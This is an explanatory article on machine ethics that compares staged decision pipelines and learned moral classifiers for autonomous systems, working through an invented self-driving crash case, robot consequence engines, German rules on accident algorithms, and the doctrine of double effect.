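# How autonomous systems can resolve moral dilemmas: staged pipelines and learned moral judgement

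## Moral dilemmas as decision problems for a machine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it runs, without a person approving each one. Some of those choices matter morally. A driverless car may have to choose between braking, which endangers one person, and swerving, which endangers another. A program that matches kidney donors to patients decides who gets a kidney and who keeps waiting. Machine ethics is the field that studies how to build moral decision-making into such systems, and moral dilemmas are among its hardest problems. In the broad sense, a moral dilemma is a choice in which every available option harms someone or breaks a duty. An option is an action that the system could take now, together with its predicted consequences.

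Engineers have two main ways of automating the choice. A staged pipeline finds the options, removes those that a rule forbids, ranks the rest and carries out the best. A learned classifier is a statistical model trained on human moral judgements. Given a new case, it predicts which option people would call right, or prefer.

The standard example, which predates both methods, is the runaway trolley that the philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. The trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pointed out that airports and some city metros already ran driverless trains, and asked how such a train should steer if its brakes failed with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other.

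### Strict and broad dilemmas

Philosophers often use "dilemma" more narrowly. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, reserves "genuine" dilemma for a situation in which the agent does something morally wrong whatever she does, in a way that makes blame or guilt appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* lists the conditions: the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either, cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other.

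The last condition excludes many apparent dilemmas. Plato's Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone out of his mind. Two duties conflict there, but protecting people from harm plainly outweighs returning the weapon, so the case is not a dilemma in the strict sense. The case in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* is harder. A concentration camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says he will have both killed if she refuses. Ranking her duties cannot help her, because she has the same duty to save each child.

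Philosophers disagree about whether strict dilemmas exist. Kant, Mill and Ross assumed that no adequate moral theory allows them, and a short argument in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, supports that view. In this logic, O(A) means "the agent ought to do A". In a dilemma, O(A) and O(B) both hold, but A and B cannot both happen, so doing B means not doing A. If an obligation extends to whatever follows unavoidably from fulfilling it, then O(B) implies O(not A), and A is both required and forbidden. Most defenders of dilemmas find that result as hard to accept as their opponents do, and they commonly reply by denying that obligations extend in this way.

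Opponents tend to explain Sophie's case by saying that her duty is to save one child or the other. This answer seems natural in milder cases. Few people think that a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers does wrong by saving either one. A program could adopt this answer directly by treating tied options as equally acceptable and picking one. But some philosophers find it less convincing for "prohibition dilemmas", where every feasible action is morally forbidden, than for cases where two incompatible actions are morally required. Under a flat rule against injuring people, a crash in which every manoeuvre injures someone is a prohibition dilemma.

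An agent can also appear to face a dilemma because it does not know which of two duties prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one duty may still prevail in such cases. Much of a car's difficulty probably comes from this kind of uncertainty. Its sensors cannot establish whether the pedestrian will stop or keep walking, and with better information one manoeuvre might clearly be right.

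The broad definition is more useful to someone designing a machine, because the system has to act whichever side is right about strict dilemmas. A car that selects no option still keeps moving. Allen and colleagues suggest that a system could hand control to a human whenever every option might cause harm, but they ask whether such a system would be autonomous enough for its job. The answer surely depends on the time available, since an allocation program can wait for a hospital committee but a car one second from impact has no time to consult anyone.

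### What makes an option right

Moral philosophy has three main families of theory about right action, and the survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how each has been built into software. Under consequentialism, whether an action is right depends on its results. In utilitarianism, the best-known form, the right action is the one that produces the greatest net well-being for everyone. Under deontology, an action is right if it keeps to the moral rules or duties that apply, so an action with better results can still be wrong. Virtue ethics starts from character, and the right action is what a just, courageous or temperate person would do.

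Virtue ethics is the hardest of the three theories to program, although the survey lists seven works that draw on it. Consequentialism can be written as a quantity to maximise, and deontology as a list of prohibitions and requirements. A technical choice can also commit a designer to a moral theory without anyone having argued for it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If the designers attach the rewards to the outcomes of actions, the method fits consequentialism but is hard to reconcile with the idea that some acts are wrong whatever their outcomes.

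### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A machine can behave acceptably without processing any moral information. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2007) distinguished four kinds of agent. Ethical impact agents, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, only have effects that matter morally. Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty built into their design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents have these abilities as well as consciousness, intentionality and free will; Moor's prime example is a normal adult human. He thought engineers should aim for explicit agents because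 full agency was out of reach and implicit agency was too modest a goal.

For cars, the distinction depends on when the moral decision happens. If a car always brakes in a straight line when something blocks the road, its designers made the moral choice in advance and the car is an implicit agent. If it compares the danger to a pedestrian with the danger to its passenger and acts on the comparison, it is at least a simple explicit agent. Moor allows that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree.

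A learned classifier is harder to place. Zhong and colleagues describe explicit agents as able to represent ethical theories and principles and use them to analyse a situation, but a model fitted to thousands of human answers need not contain any principle that a reader could find. Moor is more permissive. He mentions training a neural network as one way to build an explicit agent, and a classifier can meet his requirement that the agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them.

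Evaluators could compare a robot's decisions with human judgements of the same cases, or ask the robot to justify its decisions and assess the justifications. Moor expected the second method to be more convincing because people disagree about ethics. This counts somewhat against classifiers, because their builders can easily report how often the model agrees with people but may struggle to extract a reason from it.

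### Written rules and collected judgements

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) sought a general method so that engineers would not have to invent ad hoc rules for every new application. They argued that simply maximising good consequences is not enough, because most people think it immoral to harvest a healthy patient's organs even to save five others. They proposed two approaches, one based on game theory and one on machine learning.

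Game theory represents a situation as a tree of possible actions, with a payoff for each party at the end of every branch. The main example is the trust game. Player 1 receives $100 and may hand any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that amount and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then return some of the money to player 1. If player 1 hands over $50, player 2 gets $150, and if player 2 returns $75, player 1 finishes with $125. The textbook analysis works backwards from the last move. If player 2 cares only about money, he returns nothing, and a player 1 who foresees this gives nothing. In practice, people in both roles usually give some money.

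Conitzer and colleagues attribute this largely to ethics, since many people think it wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted you. Adding a fixed amount of altruism to player 2's payoffs does not capture this, because what he owes depends on what player 1 did earlier. Conitzer, Letchford and Jain had already developed a procedure that solves the game, adjusts the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves it again. In the trust game, player 2 comes to care that player 1 gets back at least what she gave. The procedure covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened.

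In one dilemma, a runaway train will kill one person if player 1 does nothing and a different person if she switches the track. The two branches of the tree are mirror images, so no analysis of the tree can favour either, yet many people see a moral difference between allowing a death and causing one. The proposed fix is to mark one action at each decision point as "passive". Any method of choosing has the same difficulty, because it cannot take account of a distinction that is missing from the description of the options.

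In the machine-learning approach, people judge a set of dilemmas, and researchers describe each dilemma by its features, which are measured properties of the options. For a self-driving car, these might include the expected number of deaths under each action and who was at fault. For a kidney transplant, they might include the probability that the patient's body rejects the kidney and how urgently the patient needs it. It is doubtful whether some other features should count, such as a patient's large donation to medical research. A standard learning algorithm then fits a classifier to the judgements. The model can label an action right or wrong, estimate how wrong it is, or estimate the probability that it is wrong. Researchers have plenty of data on crash dilemmas because the MIT website Moral Machine collected millions of answers.

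People respond differently to the same dilemma when its wording or its position in a series of dilemmas changes. Conitzer and colleagues observe that a system meant to predict human judgement should reproduce these shifts, while one meant to judge coherently should avoid them. A designer therefore has to decide which purpose the classifier serves.

A staged pipeline need not contain a game tree, but as in the game-theoretic approach, someone writes down the moral content before any case arises, as rules, priorities or a definition of a fair solution. In a learned classifier, the moral content comes from people's judgements about particular cases. This difference in source separates the two families, regardless of how much mathematics or computing power a system uses.

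The contrast between staged pipelines and learned classifiers is nearly the same as an older one in machine ethics. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) describes "top-down", "bottom-up" and hybrid designs. In a top-down design, a person encodes an ethical theory or a set of principles, and the program ranks options by it. In a bottom-up design, the system acquires its moral behaviour through learning or through a process modelled on evolution. The staged pipeline is top-down, and the learned classifier is bottom-up. A program that calculates consequences by adding up expected injuries is still top-down, because a person decided that it should count injuries. Zhong and colleagues use the same division in their survey, and warn that how a given system is classified can depend on who is classifying it.

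Allen and colleagues saw problems with both programmed principles and learned moral judgement. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and an action has unlimited consequences, so a program cannot calculate them all. A designer must also decide which rules are hard constraints, which must never be violated, and which are soft constraints, which can be relaxed for the sake of other goals. In a staged pipeline, hard constraints belong in the step that removes options, and soft ones in the step that ranks them. The obvious model for learning is the moral development of children, which does not reliably produce good adults.

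The complaints have changed little in twenty years. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) keeps the three-way division and reports that top-down methods often struggle in complex situations where context matters. Its bottom-up example is Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral judgements. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) repeats the criticism that bottom-up models lack transparent justification, and adds that some hybrids combine the rigidity of rules with the opacity of learning. These criticisms come from reviews of earlier work and don't show how often each fault leads to a bad decision.

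A designer who trains a classifier on collected judgements still has to choose values, by deciding whose judgements to collect and what to do when they differ. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that someone needs the authority to select a robot's values, whether engineers encode them or teach them, and that a broad set of values may contain conflicts. Classifiers can also be combined with game-theoretic analysis. Conitzer and colleagues suggest giving the classifier the analysis's verdict as an additional feature, and using what the classifier learns to find moral considerations that the analysis missed.

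### An invented case

A single example makes the methods easier to compare. A car with one passenger is driving along a street when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. There is a barrier on one side of the car and a cycle lane with a cyclist in it on the other. The car can brake in its lane, swerve into the barrier or swerve into the cycle lane. The case and its numbers are invented. Each number is the probability that the person named at the top of the column is seriously injured.

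| Option | Pedestrian | Passenger | Cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B: swerve into the barrier | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C: swerve into the cycle lane | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Engineers disagree about whether real cars ever face such clear-cut choices, but the case separates considerations that would be hard to tell apart in a real crash. Option A puts most of the danger on the person who stepped out, B moves it to the passenger, and C moves it to a cyclist who had no part in the emergency. Because every option endangers someone, the case is a dilemma in the broad sense. It is a dilemma in the strict sense only if imposing each of these risks would be wrong and none of the three wrongs outweighs another. That is a strong assumption when the car has no safer manoeuvre left.

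The harm is always a serious injury, so only its probability and its victim vary. A consequentialist could start from the table as it stands. A deontologist would first want to know whether the car may enter the cycle lane at all, and whether endangering a bystander is worse than failing to protect someone already in danger. The table doesn't cover either question, nor does it include the pedestrian's age or whether the pedestrian had the right of way. Before a staged pipeline can choose, its designers have to specify which of these facts matter and how. A classifier's builders need people's judgements of similar cases, described in enough detail to include those facts.

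## Finding the options and describing them

The first stage of a staged pipeline uses sensor data to identify the actions the system could take, predicts what would follow from each, and records the predictions as a list of features. The injury table in the invented driving case is an example of what this stage should pass to the filter and the ranking. Later stages can do little to correct an error made in this one.

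### From sensor data to manoeuvres

A self-driving car's software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects. It assigns each object a position, a speed and a class, such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle", and uses the class to help predict how the object will move.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of the US crash investigators. The perception system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision, but it kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the planning software never produced a reasonable plan for avoiding the crash. A better rule for ranking plans would therefore not have helped.

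When perception works, a common type of motion planner generates manoeuvres by sampling. It takes many end states, each a combination of sideways position, speed and arrival time, and computes a smooth path from the car's current state to each one. Seven sideways positions, five speeds and four arrival times give 140 candidates. The planner discards the paths the car cannot physically drive and compares the others with the predicted movements of everyone nearby. Scoring the remaining paths is a separate step.

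The sideways part of a path is often a fifth-degree polynomial, whose six coefficients can match the car's position, velocity and acceleration at both ends. If the car drives straight ahead before and after the manoeuvre, a sideways shift of D metres in T seconds follows

d(t) = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), where τ = t/T.

The peak sideways acceleration is then about 5.8 × D/T². A three-metre swerve in two seconds needs about 4.3 m/s², which ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. The same swerve in one second needs about 17 m/s², roughly twice what they can provide. So a car can lose an option within a second, before it applies any moral rule. A one-metre shift in one second is still possible, but the planner will consider it only if its designers included one-metre shifts in the sample.

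### Simulating each action before taking it

A consequence engine simulates every action open to a robot, then chooses one based on the predicted outcomes. Alan Winfield and colleagues built one for small wheeled robots called e-pucks. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes that engine and a second version written to allow formal verification.

In the test scenario, a human is walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but bumping into the human might prevent the fall. The engine gives each outcome a harm score for each party, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling. If the human is equally safe under every action, the robot carries on with its ordinary task. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the human. Here the human's score would be 10 if the robot stayed clear and 4 if it intercepted,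 so the robot intercepts.

Other e-pucks played the humans in the physical trials. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Noise and starting conditions determined which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

The second version ran in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could move in a straight line to any square. The engine kept the actions with the least total harm to humans, then narrowed those to the ones with the least harm to the robot. A separate routine then picked the remaining action that ended closest to the robot's goal.

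Dennis and colleagues verified the engine by model checking, which explores every possible run of a program. They gave the engine four abstract actions with every combination of good and bad outcomes. They proved that it never selected an action that it predicted would leave a human in the hole unless all the other actions would too.

Even so, there was about a 72% chance that one of the two humans in the grid would fall into the hole. Neither human was in detectable danger when the robot made its first move, so the engine had no basis for ranking one safe move above another, and the robot went to the far corner because that was closest to its goal. The hole then lay between the robot and the second human, so the robot could not safely reach that human in a straight line. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless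 move now may leave only bad moves later. They also warn that the engine can perform only as well as its simulator. The grid was much cruder than the physical trials, so the 72% is not an estimate of how a real robot would perform.

### Why ranking cannot repair a missing option

The grid result illustrates a general limit. A pipeline's generator produces only some of the actions that the system could physically carry out, and the pipeline always chooses from those. Improving the ranking can only bring the choice closer to the best generated action, which may be worse than the best feasible one, however value is measured. If the car in the invented case could brake while shifting one metre, at less risk to everyone than A, B or C, a planner that sampled only full swerves would still choose among A, B and C.

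An apparent dilemma may therefore be an artefact of the generator. When every option on the list harms someone, the system cannot determine from the list whether the generator missed a harmless one. Designers can sample more finely, but doubling the number of positions, speeds and durations each turns 140 candidates into 1,120, and the car has to simulate all of them in the time available.

Leaving out an option can also change how people judge the others. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier experiments. Ezio Di Nucci found in 2013 that people became much less willing to divert the trolley once they could sacrifice themselves instead. In a 2022 study by Guzmán and colleagues, 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option in at least one war dilemma. Judgements collected on two-option dilemmas may therefore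 be a poor guide for a system with more than two options.

### Asking a language model for alternatives

A motion planner can search only the manoeuvres that its sampling scheme covers, but a large language model can propose actions that nobody listed in advance. Choi and colleagues tested this ability on 307 dilemmas, each starting with two options. They developed 156 from film plots and adapted the other 151 from a collection of risky situations that an AI system might face.

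Each dilemma then received two more options. A compromise keeps at least one central aim from each original option and specifies how to trade them off. A reframed alternative changes the conflict by introducing a new principle, stakeholder, time scale or institution. People wrote these options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The researchers screened GPT-5's output.

To compare how well people and models write alternatives, the researchers had 13 models write both kinds for the 164 dilemmas that had human-written ones. They evaluated three of the models in detail. Online raters saw two alternatives at a time and picked the better one. The percentages below are each source's average win rate against the other three, so 50% would be an even record.

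| Source of the alternative | Compromise, feasibility | Compromise, overall | Reframed, feasibility | Reframed, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human writers | 33.3 | 29.3 | 43.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 43.8 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 59.5 | 57.2 | 33.8 | 53.5 |

The models clearly beat the human writers on overall preference, but not always on feasibility. GPT-5 wrote the most popular reframed alternatives but only barely beat the humans on feasibility, and Qwen did worse than the humans. Philosophy specialists also scored a sample of the alternatives from 0 to 100 against deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical checklists. The human alternatives averaged 74.5, GPT-5's 89.2, Claude's 83.1 and Qwen's 84.4.

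The human baseline is probably low. The writers were pursuing or held graduate degrees, and each session called for at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, or roughly eight minutes each. A hospital ethics committee with a week to think might do considerably better.

The second part of the experiment measured selection. Fifteen models and a group of human participants chose among all four options. The models were told to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible in practice and helpful in resolving the conflict, and then to answer with a single letter, so the three criteria were not scored separately. A neutral prompt left out the criteria. The next table shows how often, in per cent, some of the models chose either of the added alternatives.

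| Who chose | Human-written alternatives | GPT-5-written alternatives | All dilemmas | All dilemmas, neutral prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human participants | 60.4 | 62.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 81.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.6 | 87.4 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4 | 66.4 | 59.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.6 | 88.8 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
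| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.5 | 69.2 | 48.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 23.2 | 74.8 | 47.2 | 38.8 |

Human participants chose the alternatives about equally often whether people or GPT-5 had written them. The 15 models, on average, chose human-written alternatives 41% of the time and GPT-5's 82% of the time. The models may be biased toward text that resembles their own, but the two sets of alternatives belong to different dilemmas, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. This possible bias matters for anyone who plans to have one language model propose the options and another choose among them.

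The wording of the prompt mattered too. The researchers tested 12 models with the neutral prompt, and all 12 chose the alternatives less often. An instruction to favour options that help resolve the conflict naturally pushes a model towards compromises.

These figures measure how good the proposals looked in writing, since nobody carried them out. The generation prompt also limited each action to 25 words. A pipeline would still have to turn such a proposal into something executable and predict its consequences. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, the category closest to a crash, people and models rarely chose either kind of alternative. Language models look more useful for generating options for an allocation program or an adviser, where someone has time to check the proposal, than for a car.

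### What a game tree leaves out

Even a complete list of options can be useless if the description omits what makes them morally different. In the runaway-train case from Conitzer and colleagues, player 1 decides whether the train kills player 2 or player 3. If a death counts as −1, the outcomes for the three players are (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), so swapping the names of players 2 and 3 turns one branch into the other. Any "leave" and "switch" labels on a drawing of the game tree are not formally part of the game.

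Marking one action as passive distinguishes two otherwise identical descriptions, which become "one death, passive" and "one death, active". A rule can then treat killing as worse than letting die. The filter or the ranking determines how much worse it is.

The passive action is harder to identify for a moving car than for a person standing beside a railway switch. Literally doing nothing means holding the current speed and steering angle, which would usually be the worst manoeuvre. Braking in lane is a more natural default, but it is still something the car does. If the designer marks braking as passive, hitting a pedestrian while braking counts as allowing harm, and swerving into a cyclist counts as causing it. A designer who marks no action as passive in effect treats the distinction between allowing and causing harm as irrelevant.

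Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a game tree may also need information about what people deserve. If someone's relevant conduct takes place within the game, the tree already contains it. Otherwise the designers have to add it. For a car, this depends on when the description starts. If it starts with a pedestrian already in the road, it leaves out the fact that they crossed on a red light.

### Choosing the attributes of a driving situation

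Someone still has to decide which facts belong in the description. *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to ask the public. Three of the four researchers work at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. They object that the Moral Machine varied characteristics such as age without establishing why age mattered to people. Someone might spare a child because children are less able to get out of the way, or because a child has lived for less time.

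Their method separates such reasons, which they call attributes, from the observable facts that can give rise to them. Age is an observable fact. It can bear on perceived vulnerability or on "fair innings", the idea that everyone should have an equal chance to live a certain number of years. The researchers drew their initial attributes largely from biomedical ethics, where doctors face comparable choices about scarce treatment. The attributes would eventually enter a formula such as

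U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x)),

where x is a state of the world, Aᵢ is an attribute such as physical harm, uᵢ converts it into a value and wᵢ is its weight. The method is meant to supply the list of attributes.

One hundred people aged 18 to 34, recruited on campus, read pairs of traffic scenarios, one a matter of life and death and the other ordinary driving. In one life-and-death scenario, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a crossing where a supermarket cashier and a lawyer are walking. Participants rated the relevance of every attribute from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), explained their answers and could suggest other attributes. The mean ratings were as follows.

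| Attribute | Life-or-death scenarios | Ordinary scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Pedestrian's moral responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
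| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social utility | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Gros and colleagues highlight significant differences between the two kinds of scenario in physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car. They infer that the weights may have to change with the situation. If so, a car would need to reliably detect when a situation has become critical, and a detection error could change its choice as much as an error in the weights.

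Participants also led the researchers to add energy efficiency and environmental harm, which includes damage to animals and property. Only about half of the participants thought the original list fully described the car's decision. This suggests the method can find omissions, but it cannot prove that a list is complete.

The ratings should not be used directly as weights in the formula. They measure whether an attribute seems relevant, and when an attribute appeared in several scenarios, the researchers kept its highest score because they wanted to know whether it was ever relevant. The participants were students and university staff. Gros and colleagues keep even the lowest-scoring attributes because they think legislators should decide whether to drop them.

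### Features that the car may not use

German policy has already ruled out using some of the information that these participants considered relevant. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which transport minister Alexander Dobrindt appointed in July 2016, published 20 guidelines the following June. According to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE, the guidelines prohibit distinguishing between individuals by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

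Under this rule, a car could not use fair innings to choose a victim, because that attribute depends on age. The rule may also exclude perceived vulnerability, since the Dutch scenarios illustrated it with disabilities. However, according to Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us*, the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. A car may therefore be able to count the people at risk, as long as it does not sort them by personal characteristics.

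The legal argument behind the rule concerns human dignity. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) starts from the principles that nobody may be reduced to a mere object and that all people have equal worth. If the law permitted algorithms to decide who lives, people could take this as approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

The commission's guidelines were advisory, and legislation followed in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was intended to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular operation, at first within fixed areas. The resulting act added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable,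 the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. This provision is narrower than the commission's rule in one respect, because it refers only to danger to life, while the rule covers unavoidable accidents in general.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) sets out the detailed requirements for approval and operation. A law of 12 May 2026 amended this ordinance, but that does not show whether parliament has also changed section 1e of the act, so a manufacturer would need to check the act's current text.

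Deleting age from the list of features does not remove its influence. Walking speed helps a car predict where a pedestrian will be in one second, and it varies with age and disability. The same impact also tends to injure an older person more severely. Since risk is probability multiplied by severity, a car with accurate severity estimates could treat a 75-year-old and a 25-year-old differently even if its code had no rule about age. Its designers could prevent this by using the same severity estimate for all adults, but the car's injury predictions would then be less accurate.

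## Removing the options that are forbidden

Once a system has a list of options with predicted consequences, the permissibility filter removes any option that breaks a rule, whatever its other merits. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, treat each moral principle as a function that takes the state of the world ω and the set of options Φ and returns the permitted options, Perm(Φ, ω) ⊆ Φ. If several equally important principles apply, an option must satisfy all of them, so the filter takes the intersection of their permitted sets.

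In their pipeline, the system then picks the permitted option that best serves its ordinary goal, usually the one with the highest expected utility. If several options tie, it picks one at random.

Baum and colleagues argue that attaching a large reward to saving lives can't replace the filter. They imagine a hospital robot that serves three patients and sometimes has to recharge. A patient in front of the robot needs resuscitation, and the battery has enough power for that but not for the trip back to the charger afterwards. If more emergencies are likely later, leaving to recharge can have the higher expected utility. Baum and colleagues think the robot should treat the patient in front of it. They add that people who disagree still have a reason not to build a robot that would leave, because nobody who saw it turn away from a dying patient would trust it. They concede that a complete moral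 agent could count that loss of trust among the consequences, but they don't think today's systems are such agents.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early filter for weapons, the ethical governor. According to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), it suppresses, restricts or changes an autonomous system's lethal output to keep that output within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a newer governor for robots that handle objects, which combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a symbolic check of the rules.

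### Two rules in the driving case

Suppose the car in the invented case must not steer towards anyone who is not already in danger. This rule removes option C, the swerve into the cycle lane, and leaves A (braking) and B (hitting the barrier). If the car's ordinary goal is to finish the journey, it chooses A, because B would cut the journey short.

Adding up the injury probabilities gives 0.32 expected serious injuries for A, 0.22 for B and 0.19 for C. So the filter removed C, the option with the fewest expected injuries, and the choice step selected A, the one with the most. Removing C is consistent with the purpose of a deontological rule, which is to forbid some options even when they would cause the least harm. Selecting A looks more like a design fault, because the choice step had no moral content. A designer who cares about injuries among the permitted options has to include a moral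 ranking in that step too.

Small changes in a rule's wording can change which options it removes. A rule against *raising the risk* of anyone who is not already in serious danger would also remove B, because B raises the passenger's risk from 0.02 under braking to 0.20.

Now suppose the rule forbids any option that exposes anyone to a risk above 0.10. Option A exposes the pedestrian to a risk of 0.30, B exposes the passenger to 0.20, and C exposes the cyclist to 0.15. The filter removes all three, so the car has no options left to choose from.

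### When no option survives

Baum and colleagues use the term "liveness" for the requirement that a system never stop operating. In their framework, a single principle always permits at least one option, because it sorts the options into classes and permits the top class. But two equally important principles can together rule out every option. For example, a principle requiring the fewest expected injuries would permit only C, while the steering rule permits only A and B. The simplest protection is to choose principles that always have a permitted option in common. Baum and colleagues also mention taking the union of the permitted sets instead of the intersection, but here the union is A, B and C, so the filter would remove nothing.

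Another remedy is to relax a rule. If the car raises the 0.10 limit until an option passes, C passes at 0.15. If it also keeps the steering rule, C stays out and B passes at 0.20. The outcome depends on which rule the car relaxes first, so designers need to rank the principles by how serious it is to break them.

A designer can also specify a fixed fallback, such as braking in lane. Engineers can test it thoroughly in advance, and the car needs no time to select it. But in this case braking is option A, which has both the highest risk to any one person and the highest total risk. The car could therefore take any of the three options, depending on which remedy the designer chooses.

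The system could also ask a human. A small puzzle known as "cake or death" shows when this pays. In the version that van Otterlo (2018), in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, programs, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake or to kill three people, and each is equally likely. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and an unethical act earns nothing. The expected values are:

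- bake: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- kill: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- ask, then do the ethical thing: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0

Asking is the best option because the agent can then match its action to the answer. But the example assumes that the answer is free, immediate and always correct. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, asking is worth 2*p*, which is better than killing outright only when *p* is above 0.75. Even if the answer is always correct, killing outright is better when the delay reduces the value of asking by more than 0.5. The example also gives no penalty for killing people wrongly, which is why killing without asking scores higher than baking without asking.

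This remedy mainly suits allocation programs, since a car in an emergency has no time to ask. The designers of an allocation program have to decide which questions it should ask. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise teams that use AI coding agents to list in advance the kinds of choices an agent must refer to a person. They haven't tested this advice with any team.

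### Double effect as a test

The steering rule and the risk limit suit only driving. Philosophers have also proposed general principles that could serve as filters, and some researchers have turned these into formal tests. The doctrine of double effect covers actions with both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, break it into these conditions:

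1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount γ.
3. The agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in the situation and have to act.

Their formal version checks the first four. They leave the fifth for later because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute.

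To check the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Without the man, the trolley keeps going, so the program classes his death as a means and rejects the push. In the driving case, option C passes because swerving would still protect the pedestrian if the cyclist were not there. The cyclist's injury is therefore only a side effect.

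This test is rough because it deletes the whole person, not just the injury, so it cannot distinguish needing someone to be present from needing them to be hurt. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also acknowledge that its results are unintuitive when both effects involve the same object, as when a bat hits a window and the window breaks.

The second condition depends heavily on γ. With braking as the baseline and each expected injury counted as −1, option C lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.28 and raises the cyclist's by 0.15, for a net benefit of 0.13. Option B lowers the pedestrian's risk by the same amount but raises the passenger's by 0.18, for a net benefit of 0.10. Both options pass if γ is 0.05, but if it is 0.12, only C passes, and the steering rule has already removed C. The doctrine requires the good to outweigh the harm significantly but doesn't specify by how much.

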